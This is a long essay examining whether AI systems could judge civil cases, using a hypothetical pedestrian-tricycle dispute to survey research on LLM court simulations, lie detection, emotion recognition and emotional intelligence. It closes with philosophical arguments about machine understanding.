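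*Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated court in which LLMs play the judge, the plaintiff and the defendant. They take real Chinese civil cases through five stages, from the opening formalities to the judgment. Because a full transcript would be long and repetitive, another model summarises the important stages for use in later ones. In a set of 30 cases, the researchers replaced only this summarising model, trying two weaker ones in turn, and the average score of the judgments fell from 5.47 to 5.07 and 5.00. Scores for who was liable and for how much fell further than scores for the legal basis, so the weaker summaries probably lost more of the facts than of the law.

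Simulating a trial raised scores only slightly compared with asking the same model to write a judgment directly from the facts. Across 100 cases, the average rose from 5.11 to 5.19 with Kimi-K2.5 as judge and from 4.98 to 5.31 with GLM. Kimi-K2.5 also scored the judgments, so in the first comparison it was grading its own work, though it had the real judgment for comparison. More importantly for fact-finding, the simulated judge was given the facts that the real court had established. The parties were also models working from the case file, so no witness could remember something new or break down under questioning. The simulation therefore tests whether a system can organise a dispute and divide responsibility after someone else has found the facts.

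Documents may also be forged, and AI has made forgery easier. Software that claims to recognise AI-written text has a poor reputation. *How different judgment strategies affect accuracy in generative AI text discrimination* cites studies that found most publicly available detectors only about 50 to 70 per cent accurate. Newer general-purpose models seem to do much better. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), researchers asked models whether a person or an AI had written a document's prose, and which had supplied its ideas. The leading models rarely mistook a fully human document for an AI's. Accuracy also correlated strongly with general ability (0.94), so it may continue to improve as models do.

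For a court, however, authorship is only a clue to whether a document is true. The florist might use a chatbot to tidy up an honest statement, and the bakery's manager could type a false maintenance record himself. To check the record, someone would have to compare it with the repair shop's invoices or the tricycle's brakes.

### Telling lies from truth

People are poor at detecting lies by watching and listening. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged statements in real time, without training or aids. They were right 54 per cent of the time on average, where chance would give 50. They correctly classified 61 per cent of truths but only 47 per cent of lies, which fits a general tendency to assume that others are honest. They also did better with lies they could hear than with lies they could only see.

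Professional experience does not seem to help much. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people who assess credibility for a living also judged unreliably, while feeling confident in their ability. Trial judges may be right about more than 54 per cent of witnesses, because they also have documents, other witnesses and cross-examination to go on, while the people in these studies had only the speaker. But the figure suggests that a judge who disbelieves Mrs Pell because of how she looks and sounds has very little to rely on.

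Machines do better with written statements. Loconte and colleagues combined the results of 3,653 computer models that classify statements as true or false from their words alone, and estimated an average accuracy of 74.4 per cent when half the statements were lies. Older methods, in which trained people score a statement against a checklist, reach about 70 per cent. Because such different methods reach similar accuracy, the team suspects a ceiling of 70 to 75 per cent. LLMs did slightly worse than simple statistical methods, perhaps because most researchers had only prompted them, not trained them for the task.

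Part of the 20-point lead over unaided people comes from a difference in tasks. About four in ten of the reports dealt with fake reviews, which have little in common with testimony. For statements collected in face-to-face experiments, which are closer to a witness's situation, the predicted accuracy was 62 per cent, with a wide margin of error. Only about an eighth of the reports used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify. Models were nearly five percentage points less accurate on average when tested on a dataset they had not learned from, and some earlier models did no better than chance when they moved from one kind of lie to another. The literature search ended in March 2025, so the ceiling applies to methods that are now at least a year and a half old. Newer models may exceed it, but researchers would have to show this on lies the models had not been trained on.

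LLMs have also shown strong biases towards judging people truthful or judging them to be lying. Markowitz and Hancock, in *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, found that early models judged between 67 and 99 per cent of statements to be true, compared with 59 to 64 per cent for people. Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, found the opposite bias when they showed Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024, interrogations of people who might have cheated. It judged more than three-quarters of them to be lying. When the same model assessed people talking about their friends, it judged 71.7 per cent of the statements to be true and reached its best accuracy, 57.7 per cent. It seems to have relied on the setting at least as much as on the speaker, which is worrying in a courtroom, where every witness is under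 questioning.

In one of these studies, the model caught 85.8 per cent of the lies but recognised only 19.5 per cent of the truths (Higley, 2025, *Can AI tell when someone's lying?*). If half the speakers were lying, it would be right about 53 per cent of the time, much like a person, but if only one in ten were lying, that would fall to about 26 per cent. When Markowitz and Levine used a realistic proportion of liars, Gemini's accuracy similarly fell to 15.9 per cent, on interviews where people score over 70.

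### What a 70 per cent lie detector would tell a judge

A tool without any such lean could still mislead a court. Suppose that it is right 70 per cent of the time about liars and truth-tellers alike, and that 10 per cent of witnesses lie. Nobody knows the real proportion, but most witnesses are probably honest. Out of 1,000 witnesses, the tool would produce these results:

| | Flagged as lying | Not flagged | Total |
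|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Truthful | 270 | 630 | 900 |
| All witnesses | 340 | 660 | 1,000 |

Only 70 of the 340 people the tool flags are lying, or about 21 per cent, because honest witnesses far outnumber liars. For a flagged witness to be more likely lying than not, the tool would have to be right more than 90 per cent of the time. The tool is also less accurate overall than a judge who believed everyone, who would be right about 900 of the 1,000 witnesses but catch no liars. Loconte and colleagues found the same weakness in their data. Where nine statements in ten were of one kind, the predicted accuracy was 83.6 per cent, which is worse than the 90 per cent achieved by always guessing the common kind.

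Unaided people do worse. With Bond and DePaulo's figures, they would flag 47 of the 100 liars and 351 of the 900 truthful witnesses, so only about 12 per cent of those they flagged would be lying. The tool is still somewhat informative, and a judge could in theory use it alongside other evidence. If the other evidence put the probability that the loader was lying at 50 per cent, a flag would raise it to 70 per cent.

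That could be enough to decide a civil case, but the calculation only works if the tool adds information the judge has not already taken into account. If the judge already doubts Mrs Pell because she hesitates, and the tool flags her for the same hesitation, adding the flag to the judge's doubt counts the hesitation twice. The tool's result may also seem more independent than it is because it is presented as a number.

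Even a perfect lie detector might not help the judge decide whether the rider rang his bell. The florist and the loader may both believe what they say, and then the test would detect no lie from either of them.

### Judging what is plausible

Some legal scholars object that a system trained on text lacks the experience needed to tell a likely story from an unlikely one. A judge has stood in dark lanes, misjudged distances and forgotten what time something happened, while an LLM has only processed descriptions of these things. Researchers can test the part of this objection that concerns the senses by giving models sound and video.

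Miah, Anika and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, tested whether AI models could detect lies in 121 clips from real trials and 320 videos of people describing someone they liked or disliked, sometimes truthfully and sometimes not. GPT-4o, given transcripts and a few labelled examples, correctly judged about 80 per cent of the trial clips and 56 per cent of the other videos. Models given only the video, without examples or further training, scored between 50 and 52 per cent on both sets. Adding the transcript raised their score on the trial clips to about 64 per cent, still well below GPT-4o's score without video.

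The 80 per cent figure is less impressive than it looks, because statements in the trial dataset were labelled by the outcome of the case, with a guilty verdict counting as evidence of lying. A model could therefore score well by agreeing with juries, even when they were wrong. The other videos have better labels, because the speakers were told to lie or tell the truth. On those videos, GPT-4o did about as well as Bond and DePaulo's human judges.

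The video models failed partly because they missed visual details. One was trained on two frames per second, too few to catch a brief expression, and another described a woman as making few hand gestures when human observers had recorded complex hand movements. Smaller networks that Miah and colleagues trained specifically for the task, using ten frames per second, reached 82 per cent on the trial clips from video alone. But the same type of network reached only 54 per cent on the other videos, so capturing more detail may not be enough. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may extract more from a recording. But people also gain little from watching a speaker, so it is unclear how much useful information is there.

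The models' stated reasons are more troubling for Mrs Pell. They often treated vagueness, hesitation and filler words as signs of lying. In the videos about liked and disliked people, Llama 3.1 cited vagueness 16 times, labelled the speaker a liar each time, and was wrong 11 times. A frightened woman who loses her thread and changes her mind about the bell would likely be judged a liar too. Giving the model a camera would not necessarily stop it from misinterpreting how honest people talk.

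The rest of the objection concerns knowledge of ordinary life, such as whether someone looking at her phone would hear a bell over the noise of a loading bay. Text contains a great deal of this knowledge, and judges also learn much of it second-hand, such as how a cargo tricycle reverses. Researchers have started comparing models' common sense with people's. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* describes a test in which both rate thousands of statements such as "An accountant is good at mathematics and logic". Agreeing with most people about such statements is very different from deciding whether this rider is likely to have stopped and looked that afternoon. In a closer test, models and judges would choose between rival accounts of incidents that researchers had secretly filmed.

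### Deciding whether the evidence is enough

Once the judge has assessed the witnesses, the evidence still has to meet the standard of proof. In October 2025 the University of North Carolina's law school held a mock criminal trial with three AI jurors, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025) describes the case, which the law professor Joseph Kennedy based on one he had defended. The defendant, a Black 17-year-old, had stood behind a white student with what the victim called a menacing stare while someone else demanded money. The prosecution said his presence helped the robbery, but he testified he knew nothing about it.

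Law students played the lawyers and witnesses without a script, and software converted their words to text for the models. ChatGPT leaned towards convicting at first but switched after exchanging arguments with the other two models, and all three voted to acquit. They found too little evidence that the boy shared the robber's intent. In the real case, the judge convicted quickly, and the state's court of appeals upheld the conviction.

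The demonstration showed that current models can follow live testimony in text form and apply a standard of proof to it coherently, but it could not show that they found the truth. The witnesses were acting, so there was no real event behind their testimony, and nobody has independent proof of what the real defendant intended. The real judge also heard different people give evidence, which alone might explain the different result. The models never saw the stare on which much of the prosecution's case depended. Because they discussed the case before voting, their unanimity is weaker evidence than three separate verdicts would be.

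Some of the models returned a verdict of undecided with a confidence score of about 0.55. The philosopher Matthew Kotzen, who spoke on a panel after the trial, pointed out that if 0.55 means a 55 per cent probability of guilt, the verdict has to be not guilty, because that is far short of proof beyond reasonable doubt. In Mrs Pell's civil claim, the same probability would be enough for her to win, since she only has to show that her account is more likely than not. The score may have meant something else, such as the model's confidence in its answer, and a court would need to know which before using it.

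Chakravarti, who studies juries, argues in *AI is showing up in court cases* (2026) that no such number can capture reasonable doubt. She holds that jurors must consider the quality of their uncertainty as well as its quantity, including whether it calls for more discussion or means that the evidence falls short. She is right that the same degree of uncertainty can differ in quality. After hearing six witnesses who disagree, a judge might be 55 per cent sure that the rider failed to look. The judge might be equally sure after hearing only one witness, when a security camera may have recorded everything, and should then ask for the recording.

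It is less clear that a machine can't make this distinction. In its final opinion, ChatGPT noted that the record lacked proof that the boy shared the robber's intent or had helped, and called the record ambiguous on that point. A better test would remove one important document from a file and see whether the system requested it before deciding.

A system's probabilities can also be tested. They are calibrated if about 55 per cent of the findings it rates as 55 per cent likely turn out to be true, and likewise at every other level. Checking this takes a large set of disputes in which the researchers know what happened, some witnesses lie and others honestly misremember. Sun and colleagues' filmed event is a small version of such a dispute, with a single account to recover and no one trying to deceive.

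## Can a machine understand what people feel?

Mrs Pell's fear bears on both her credibility and her compensation, but no document can directly establish what she feels. The judge has to infer it from what she says, how she behaves and what other people have noticed.

Handling her fear well could involve four abilities. The judge might recognise that she is afraid, and infer what caused the fear and how it is likely to affect her. The judge might respond appropriately, perhaps by offering her a break before asking about the bell again. The judge might also feel something, such as pity or a trace of the same fear. Most people can do all four to some degree, so people ordinarily use "understanding feelings" to mean all of them, but a machine could have some without the others.

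### Recognising an emotion

Software that reads emotion from faces usually records the face with a camera, measures how its muscles move, and matches the pattern to one of a few named emotions. Researchers commonly describe the movements with the Facial Action Coding System, which gives each one a number. Raising the corners of the lips, for example, is action unit 12. People used to do this coding by hand, but *More than just smiling* explains that researchers increasingly use neural networks. Voice systems measure loudness, intonation and rhythm. Intonation differs between cultures, which makes it hard to build one system that works everywhere.

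Emotion-recognition programs do well on standard sets of pictures. *Overconfident, but angry at least* cites a study in which FaceReader, a commercial program, correctly identified 88 per cent of expressions, compared with 85 per cent for people. *Real-Time Emotion Recognition Performance of Mobile Devices* (2026) describes a simple method that uses a phone's sensors. The method beat the average human rater on five of seven emotions and was clearly worse only on contempt.

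However, most of the faces in the standard sets are posed. According to *Faking It Isn't Making It*, the makers of some widely used sets told people which muscles to move. For disgust, they told them to wrinkle the nose, part the lips and pull the lower lip down. This produces exaggerated faces that all look much the same. For spontaneous expressions, *A Review of 25 Spontaneous and Dynamic Facial Expression Databases* reports typical accuracy of 50 to 70 per cent for software and 15 to 65 per cent for human observers. The software still compares well with people, but neither is accurate enough to rely on when judging a single witness.

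The difficulty may be that faces do not reliably show emotion. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. A facial pattern can reveal an emotion only if people usually make it when they feel that emotion and rarely make it otherwise. To be useful everywhere, it must also hold across situations and cultures. The review found weak evidence that people make the expected faces, and very little evidence that those faces are specific to one emotion. In an analysis of 76 studies, people made the expected face in about 22 per cent of emotional episodes on average, with a range of 11 to 35 per cent across emotions. In an earlier, smaller version of the analysis, fear was the only emotion tested for which the expected face appeared no more reliably than chance.

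Psychologists have long treated a smile that wrinkles the corners of the eyes as a sign of real happiness, yet in one study only 8 of 55 judo fighters smiled this way after winning, and all eight were interacting with someone at the time. Western researchers call a wide-eyed, gasping face fear, but Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea reliably interpret it as a threat. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* found little evidence of universal emotion perception among the Hadza of Tanzania.

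For a court, the main danger is reading too much into a calm face. Suppose the judge thinks Mrs Pell is as likely as not to be afraid, and she never makes the expected frightened face. If frightened people make that face 22 per cent of the time and nobody else ever does, its absence lowers the probability that she is afraid only from 50 per cent to about 44 per cent (0.78 ÷ 1.78). A sharper camera would not help, because most frightened people do not make the face. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the technology detects facial movements rather than emotions. They think companies that try to read inner states from the face alone may be asking the wrong question.

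They do not claim that faces are meaningless, and later work suggests that faces express more than six stereotyped emotions. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* analysed 45,231 videos of people's reactions in North America, Europe and Japan, and identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences. A network could learn these patterns, but an association found across tens of thousands of videos may still be of little help in judging what one woman in a witness box feels.

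Context seems to help more. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* examined photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. The actors were moderately consistent only when portraying fear, happiness and surprise, and viewers judged the same faces differently when they knew the scenario. This favours a system that reads the whole case file and treats the face as one small clue. Unlike software that only measures facial muscle movements, LLMs that accept images can already work this way.

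It is also hard to tell when any system is right. Barrett and colleagues point out that researchers have to establish what someone feels by asking the person, asking observers, or assuming that a situation causes a particular emotion, such as that a snake causes fear. "Accuracy" therefore often means agreement with somebody's judgment. People in a laboratory have little reason to misreport their feelings, but Mrs Pell's compensation depends partly on what she reports.

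### Inferring what someone feels and why

Psychologists use short stories to test how well someone understands what other people feel. In one, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker chooses what Alfonso most likely feels from joy, hope, regret, relief and sadness. The intended answer is relief. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (2025), Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro gave five tests of this general kind to six models, including ChatGPT-o1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times in December 2024 and January 2025. The models averaged 81 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for the people in the tests' original validation studies.

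The table gives the average scores and, for comparison, what someone would score by choosing answers at random.

| What the test asks | Models | People | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which action would best help someone who is upset | 78% | 52% | 25% |
| What someone is likely to feel, or what caused the feeling | 78% | 60% | 20% |
| Which two emotions someone is feeling | 85% | 67% | 20% |
| What you would think if you were upset at work | 86% | 56% | 50% |
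| What you would do about another person's emotion at work | 75% | 45% | 20% |

The models have their largest leads over people, 30 points, on the two workplace tests, but these are also the least fair comparisons. Both tests ask people what they would think or do, so someone who honestly says they would brood over criticism loses marks, even if they know that brooding is unhelpful. A model has no such habits to lower its score, and it can get 86 per cent for controlling its own anger without having any. The 18-point leads on the two tests of what somebody else feels are better evidence of an advantage in knowledge.

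The models may also have seen some of the questions in training, because the full lists for three of the tests are online. But the models did just as well on the questions about your own thoughts at work, which are under copyright restrictions. This is evidence that memorisation doesn't fully explain their scores, although restricted material can still end up in training data.

Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of all five tests. They asked 434 people to compare its 105 scenarios with the originals, and 88 per cent of the new scenarios were not very similar to any original. Another 467 people then took the tests. The new and old versions were equally difficult on average, and people's scores on the two correlated moderately (0.46). This suggests that the model could use emotional concepts in new situations, which is what functional understanding requires. The model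 could invent plausible situations, but it had less control over how hard they were. People scored 93 per cent on its version of the first test in the table, compared with 69 per cent on the original, but only 47 per cent on its version of the third, compared with 68 per cent on the original.

A high score on these tests means agreeing with experts or with a psychological theory about what a typical person would feel, but a court needs to know what a particular person felt. *Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025) came closer to testing this by having language models predict the emotions that people had disclosed when describing their own experiences. None of the models, which included GPT-4o, exceeded 40 per cent accuracy without being shown examples. Some of the fall from 80 per cent may be due to a stricter task, since answering "sad" when the writer said "lonely" counts as an error but is only a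 small misunderstanding. Still, two people can react very differently to the same accident, and a system that predicts the typical reaction will be wrong about the person who reacts unusually.

People also conceal what they feel. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, tested nine models on 480 questions and scenarios in Chinese and English. GPT-5 recognised 60 per cent of openly shown emotions in English but only 32 per cent of hidden ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on hidden emotions in English, at 38 per cent. In one scenario, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature without saying what is wrong with it, and the colleague replies, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most models interpreted the reply as hurt feelings, but the expected answer was dislike and dissatisfaction.

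People might not score any higher, since hidden emotions are hard for everyone to read. But confusing resistance with hurt could matter in court, where witnesses have to stay polite. If the loader answered a question about his employer in the same restrained way, a judge would want to know whether he felt hurt or was refusing to cooperate.

Much of this depends on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want and intend. A standard test describes someone who leaves an object in one place and does not see it moved. To predict where that person will look, the test-taker has to keep the person's false belief separate from the facts. Schlegel and colleagues cite research in which LLMs match or exceed many people on such tasks. Lv and colleagues cite other work in which models handle layered reasoning about beliefs but have trouble interpreting social blunders and indirect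 remarks. Mrs Pell's case needs both skills. The rider may have believed that Mrs Pell had heard the bell, and whether that belief was reasonable depends partly on how she was behaving.

### Responding to someone in distress

People often judge AI replies to be kinder than human ones. Schlegel and colleagues cite a study in which ChatGPT-3.5 answered patients' medical questions from an online forum, and raters scored its replies significantly higher than doctors' replies for both quality and empathy. Doctors answering strangers online may be in a hurry, while a model's hundredth reply can be as patient as its first. The result therefore shows that a machine can produce caring words more reliably than busy professionals, but not that those doctors would be less caring in person.

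In 2024, Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak reported that messages written by AI made people feel more heard than messages written by humans, but that people felt less heard when they learned that a message came from AI. One likely reason is that we value sympathy partly as a sign that someone has given us time and attention. A litigant would normally know that her judge was a machine, so ratings from people who weren't told who wrote a message probably overestimate how much the judge's kind words would comfort her.

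A model that recognises emotions well does not always respond well to them. In tests by Lv and colleagues, GPT-5 was the second most accurate model overall at recognising and reasoning about emotions in both Chinese and English. The researchers then compared the models' conversational replies in pairs and ranked the models by Elo rating, a score based on wins and losses that is also used in chess. GPT-5 came last of the nine models in Chinese and eighth in English. Excluding draws, it won only 1.4 per cent of its English comparisons with Kimi-K2, a model from China that was much less accurate at recognition.

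In one scenario, a woman has prepared a candlelit dinner for her wedding anniversary, and her husband comes home late without a gift, although he remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. The reply from Doubao, made by the Chinese company ByteDance, identified what hurt most, that he remembered someone else's occasion and forgot hers. GPT-5's reply included a brief acknowledgment of her feelings and then a list of ways to raise the subject with him. Lv and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may reward safe, formulaic replies. If so, the weakness comes from training and may be fairly easy to correct.

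The ranking also rewards warmth that would be out of place in court. Gemini's reply to someone hiding under the covers while their parents argued about divorce began by offering a tight hug. This scored well for naturalness, but no judge should talk to Mrs Pell like that. GPT-5's replies were less natural, but in English they ranked second for helping people manage their emotions, which is closer to what a judge needs to do when a witness is crying.

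A better test for a court would measure how the system's questioning affects the evidence. Researchers could stage an incident, as Sun and colleagues did with their film, and have the system question witnesses who found it upsetting. If its pauses and rephrased questions drew out more accurate detail, it would be serving the court well, whether or not anyone found it warm. The test should also check for overreaction. Most models in the nine-model study tended to overestimate how serious a crisis was when the signals conflicted. Several gave a raised risk rating to someone who was frustrated at work but looking forward to a holiday. A judge with the same tendency might stop a trial unnecessarily or award too much for ordinary distress.

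### Whether a machine feels anything

None of these results shows whether a model feels emotion. An LLM learns from text written by people who have feelings, so it would learn to write convincingly about fear whether or not it felt any. Developers can also train a model to say that it has feelings or to deny it, so what it says about them is almost no evidence either way. We have more evidence about Mrs Pell's feelings because she has a body and a history like ours, and we were afraid when we were in her position.

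Philosophers and scientists disagree about what would count as better evidence. Functionalists define an emotion by what it does. On their view, fear is whatever state tends to arise from danger, direct attention and drive escape, so a machine organised in the right way would have it. They can still doubt that any present model is organised that way. Others think that emotion depends on a living body, with a racing heart and a life to protect, and that a system trained on text has only descriptions of these things. The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that conscious experience is essentially subjective, so even complete outside knowledge of a bat would leave out what it is like to be one. Some conclude that we may never know whether a machine feels.

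Researchers who test the emotional intelligence of LLMs mostly set aside the question of whether the models feel anything. Lv and colleagues assume that LLMs have no subjective experience and measure what they can do. Schlegel and colleagues distinguish cognitive empathy, which is accurate reasoning about emotions, from affective empathy, which is feeling with someone. They claim only that their results bear on cognitive empathy.

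Some legal scholars think a machine cannot understand emotion without feeling it. They argue that a judge interprets a witness's manner by drawing on shared human experience, so a machine that has never been afraid cannot properly interpret Mrs Pell's fear. This implies that machines without feelings will infer emotions poorly, and the evidence so far is mixed. Some models beat people on emotional intelligence tests. If accurate inference always requires felt emotion, either those models feel something or the tests do not measure inference. The second explanation could be true, because a test-taker can learn a lot from psychology textbooks. The poor results on hidden emotions also fit the scholars' claim, although lack of feeling is only one possible cause. A system that matched experienced judges at reading concealed feelings in unfamiliar people would refute the claim, unless its defenders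 argued that the system feels emotion.

### What judging requires

Scholars disagree about whether a judge should feel anything. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues that emotions contain judgments about value. Someone who grieves is judging, among other things, that they have lost something important. If she is right, compassion can help a judge see how serious a harm is, and a judge without it may miss something. Terry Maroney, a law professor who studies judges' emotions, rejects the traditional ideal of the dispassionate judge. She argues that judges inevitably have emotions and should learn to manage them rather than pretend not to have them. Susan Bandes, another legal scholar, argues that emotion pervades the law and that lawyers should ask which emotions belong in a given decision.

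In *Automating the science and art of judging*, Chamberland (2024) worries that machines would push emotion out of judging. He argues that people have to describe judging as a task with a definite form before they can automate it, which strengthens the formal, rule-based side of law and neglects the emotional side. Like Farrands's picture of computers, this argument fits hand-written programs better than LLMs, which can learn from judgments full of sympathy and indignation without anyone first reducing mercy to a formula. But Katz and Zamir found that models weighed justice against rules much less than people did, as Chamberland would have expected.

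Others see emotion mainly as a source of error. We feel more for people who are attractive, articulate or like us, and a vivid account of suffering can move us more than a dull account of something worse. Bandes herself has criticised victim impact statements, in which victims or their families tell the court what a crime did to them, partly because they can keep jurors from feeling compassion for the defendant. Schlegel and colleagues note that mood and tiredness affect how well people handle emotional situations, and that people sometimes misread others' feelings on purpose. A model can apply knowledge about emotions more consistently. On this view, GPT-4o's lack of response to the sympathetic portrayal of a defendant would be a strength.

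Both sides need a judge who can infer what people feel, most clearly when assessing harm. To compensate Mrs Pell for her fear, the judge has to work out how it has changed her life, which depends on how often she used to walk alone, whom she visited and what she does now. Compassion might prompt a human judge to ask about these things. A machine could ask about them without feeling compassion, as long as it knew how fear limits a person's life. Researchers could test this by varying her claim. The award should stay the same if she describes identical losses in a flat voice, and rise if she has also stopped visiting her sister.

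Remorse is harder for everyone to recognize. Many courts give remorseful offenders lighter sentences, and in *Riggins v. Nevada* (1992) US Supreme Court Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote of the need to "know the heart and mind of the offender". Barrett and colleagues observe that judges and jurors routinely look for remorse in a defendant's face, and cite research in which defendants who looked untrustworthy received harsher sentences. Remorse was not among the six emotions they reviewed, but they think their conclusions hold for every emotion scientists have studied. Bandes also doubts that people can read remorse from someone's manner. If recognition is this unreliable, a court should not want a machine that imitates how judges do it. Conduct, such as confessing before the police came or repaying the money when nobody was watching, is better evidence. Judging sincerity from conduct requires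 inference, which models seem to do better than reading faces.

Mercy comes closest to requiring felt emotion. Nussbaum connects it with following the story of an offender's life closely enough to see how the person came to do wrong. A machine might follow such a story and reduce the sentence for good reasons, and if that is all mercy means, the machine has shown mercy. But some people think mercy is an attitude of one person towards another, and that a reduction without compassion is only a lighter sentence. On that view, a machine that felt nothing could never be merciful, even if it gave every offender the sentence a merciful judge would have given.

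If emotion mostly distorts judgment, a machine that felt nothing would have an advantage, but it would not automatically be neutral. LLMs learn from text in which people write more tenderly about some victims than others, and they could reproduce that pattern without feeling any tenderness. To correct for this, a system would again need recognition and inference, to identify which details in Mrs Pell's evidence invite sympathy and check whether they had changed its findings.

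Feeling may also help a judge notice when a rule leads to a cruel result. The judge is likely to feel uneasy, and the unease prompts a second look at the rule or the facts. A system without feelings would need another prompt, such as a routine check for outcomes that most people would find harsh. Asking Katz and Zamir's models to consider their sympathy for a party helped a little in this way, but a person had to think of asking.

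## Is such a machine impossible in principle?

Current models misread hidden emotions and mistake hesitation for lying, but better training might fix both faults. Some philosophers and scientists, however, have argued that no amount of work could give a machine a judge's abilities. If any of their arguments holds for every kind of machine, it will never happen and there is no date to forecast.

### The argument from the brain

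The main reason to think such a machine is possible is that people already do this work with their brains. Brains are physical systems, and nothing we know of prevents another physical system from doing the same. The philosopher David Chalmers defended a careful version of this argument in *The Singularity* (2010). *Emulation Argument For Human-Level AI*, a summary on a website for AI safety research, sets it out in four lines: the human brain is a machine; we will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long; if we emulate it, there will be AI; so, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long. To emulate the brain is to copy its workings in a computer closely enough that the copy behaves as the brain does. By "AI" Chalmers means intelligence at the human level, by "defeaters" he means events that would stop the work, such as a nuclear war, and "before long" allows for centuries.

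That is a prediction that people will build the machine. The claim that they could build it requires fewer assumptions. The version of the argument below separates the steps that different opponents reject.

1. Human brains, in human bodies, do everything that judging a case requires.
2. A brain is a physical system, and its work depends on nothing non-physical.
3. A computer could do the same work as well as a brain does.
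4. People could obtain what they would need to build or train that computer, such as measurements of a brain or examples of human behaviour.
5. Therefore, people could build a machine that judges cases as well as a person does.

The conclusion covers performance, and also functional understanding as long as the machine keeps to the same standard when the cases change. It covers conscious understanding only if we add the premise that anything that does what a brain does also has experiences as a brain does. John Searle rejects this added premise. Hubert Dreyfus, John Lucas and Roger Penrose reject premise 3 for some or all computers, and there are two more recent arguments against premise 4.

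### Skill and background knowledge

Dreyfus, an American philosopher, published *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972, when AI researchers mostly wrote out facts and rules for a program to apply. He argued that human experts do not work by applying rules. A learner driver follows rules about when to change gear, but an experienced driver responds to the road without consulting them. Dreyfus also thought that people rely on background knowledge that nobody could finish writing down, because each rule needs further rules about when it applies. A programmer might write that a bell warns pedestrians. The programmer would then have to add that some pedestrians are deaf, that a lorry can drown out a bell, and that people stop noticing a bell they hear fifty times a day. Each of those facts has exceptions too.

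The philosopher Jerry Fodor stressed a related difficulty, the frame problem, which is how to work out which of the many things one knows matter in a new situation. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts sceptical arguments by the kind of mathematical limit they involve. He notes that solving the frame problem in general would take an impractical amount of computation, but adds that Fodor does not claim people always solve it exactly. A machine would be good enough if it overlooked relevant facts no more often than a good judge does.

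Dreyfus was largely right about programs made of hand-written rules, but LLMs learn the background from examples. In 1988 he and his brother Stuart gave a different reason to doubt neural networks, the family of learning systems that includes LLMs. Any set of examples fits many generalisations, and they thought a network would generalise as people do only if it shared human needs, desires and emotions and had a body like ours.

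This later argument is harder to answer. People with bodies wrote the text that LLMs learn from, so it carries much information about how people generalise. Blind judges have presided over trials, so no single sense seems essential, although those judges still had other senses and ordinary human needs. Researchers can test the argument by giving models unfamiliar cases and checking whether they group them as people do. If the Dreyfus brothers were right, a machine without a human-like body would fall short in both performance and functional understanding. A robot with a suitable body and needs might not, so even this version of the argument does not rule out every machine.

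### The Chinese room

Searle began his 1980 argument by assuming that the machine performs perfectly. He imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes, follows the rules, and passes out other shapes, which are excellent answers. The people outside think they are writing to someone who knows Chinese, but Searle does not understand a word. A computer running a program does only what he does in the room: it manipulates symbols by their shape. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

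The usual reply is that Searle is only one part of the system. No single brain cell understands Chinese either, and the whole system of man, rulebook and characters might understand it even if he does not. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, making himself the whole system, and still understand nothing. Defenders of the reply say that his head would then contain a second mind, with beliefs and memories he does not share. It is not obvious that our intuitions about a man shuffling cards, which make this sound absurd, apply to the enormous rulebook needed to hold any conversation in Chinese.

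Searle also pointed out that a computer simulation of a storm does not make anyone wet, and asked why a simulation of a mind should think. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023) argues that some simulations are the real thing, especially when the original works on information. For example, a program that imitates a pocket calculator does add. The two sides disagree about whether understanding is more like a storm or addition, and neither has an experiment that would settle it.

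The Chinese room changes very little for Mrs Pell. Searle stipulates that the room's answers, even to new questions, are as good as a native speaker's, so it has functional understanding in the sense used here. The argument would rule out only conscious understanding, and only in a machine that has nothing but a program to produce it. As Rapaport observes, Searle accepted that our bodies with our brains are machines. He thought an artificial system with the brain's causal powers, whatever those turn out to be, could think. The argument does not settle whether a court needs more from its judge than correct answers.

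### Gödel's theorem

Another argument starts from a mathematical result that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. It concerns formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms and rules that a computer could apply. For any such system F that can handle basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct an arithmetical statement G that is true exactly when F cannot prove it. If F proved G, it could also prove that G is provable in F, which would contradict G. So if F is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, it cannot prove G, and G is therefore true.

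The British philosopher Lucas, in 1961, and the mathematical physicist Penrose, in books from 1989 onwards, used this result to argue that no computer could equal a human mind. They start by supposing that a computer could prove everything a human mathematician can. Its output would then match some formal system F. A human mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the statement G for F is true, but the computer can never prove it. The mathematician can therefore do something the computer cannot, which contradicts the starting assumption. *Mind, Mechanism and Materialism* (2025), an essay against the view that the mind is a computer, still lists this argument among the serious challenges to that view.

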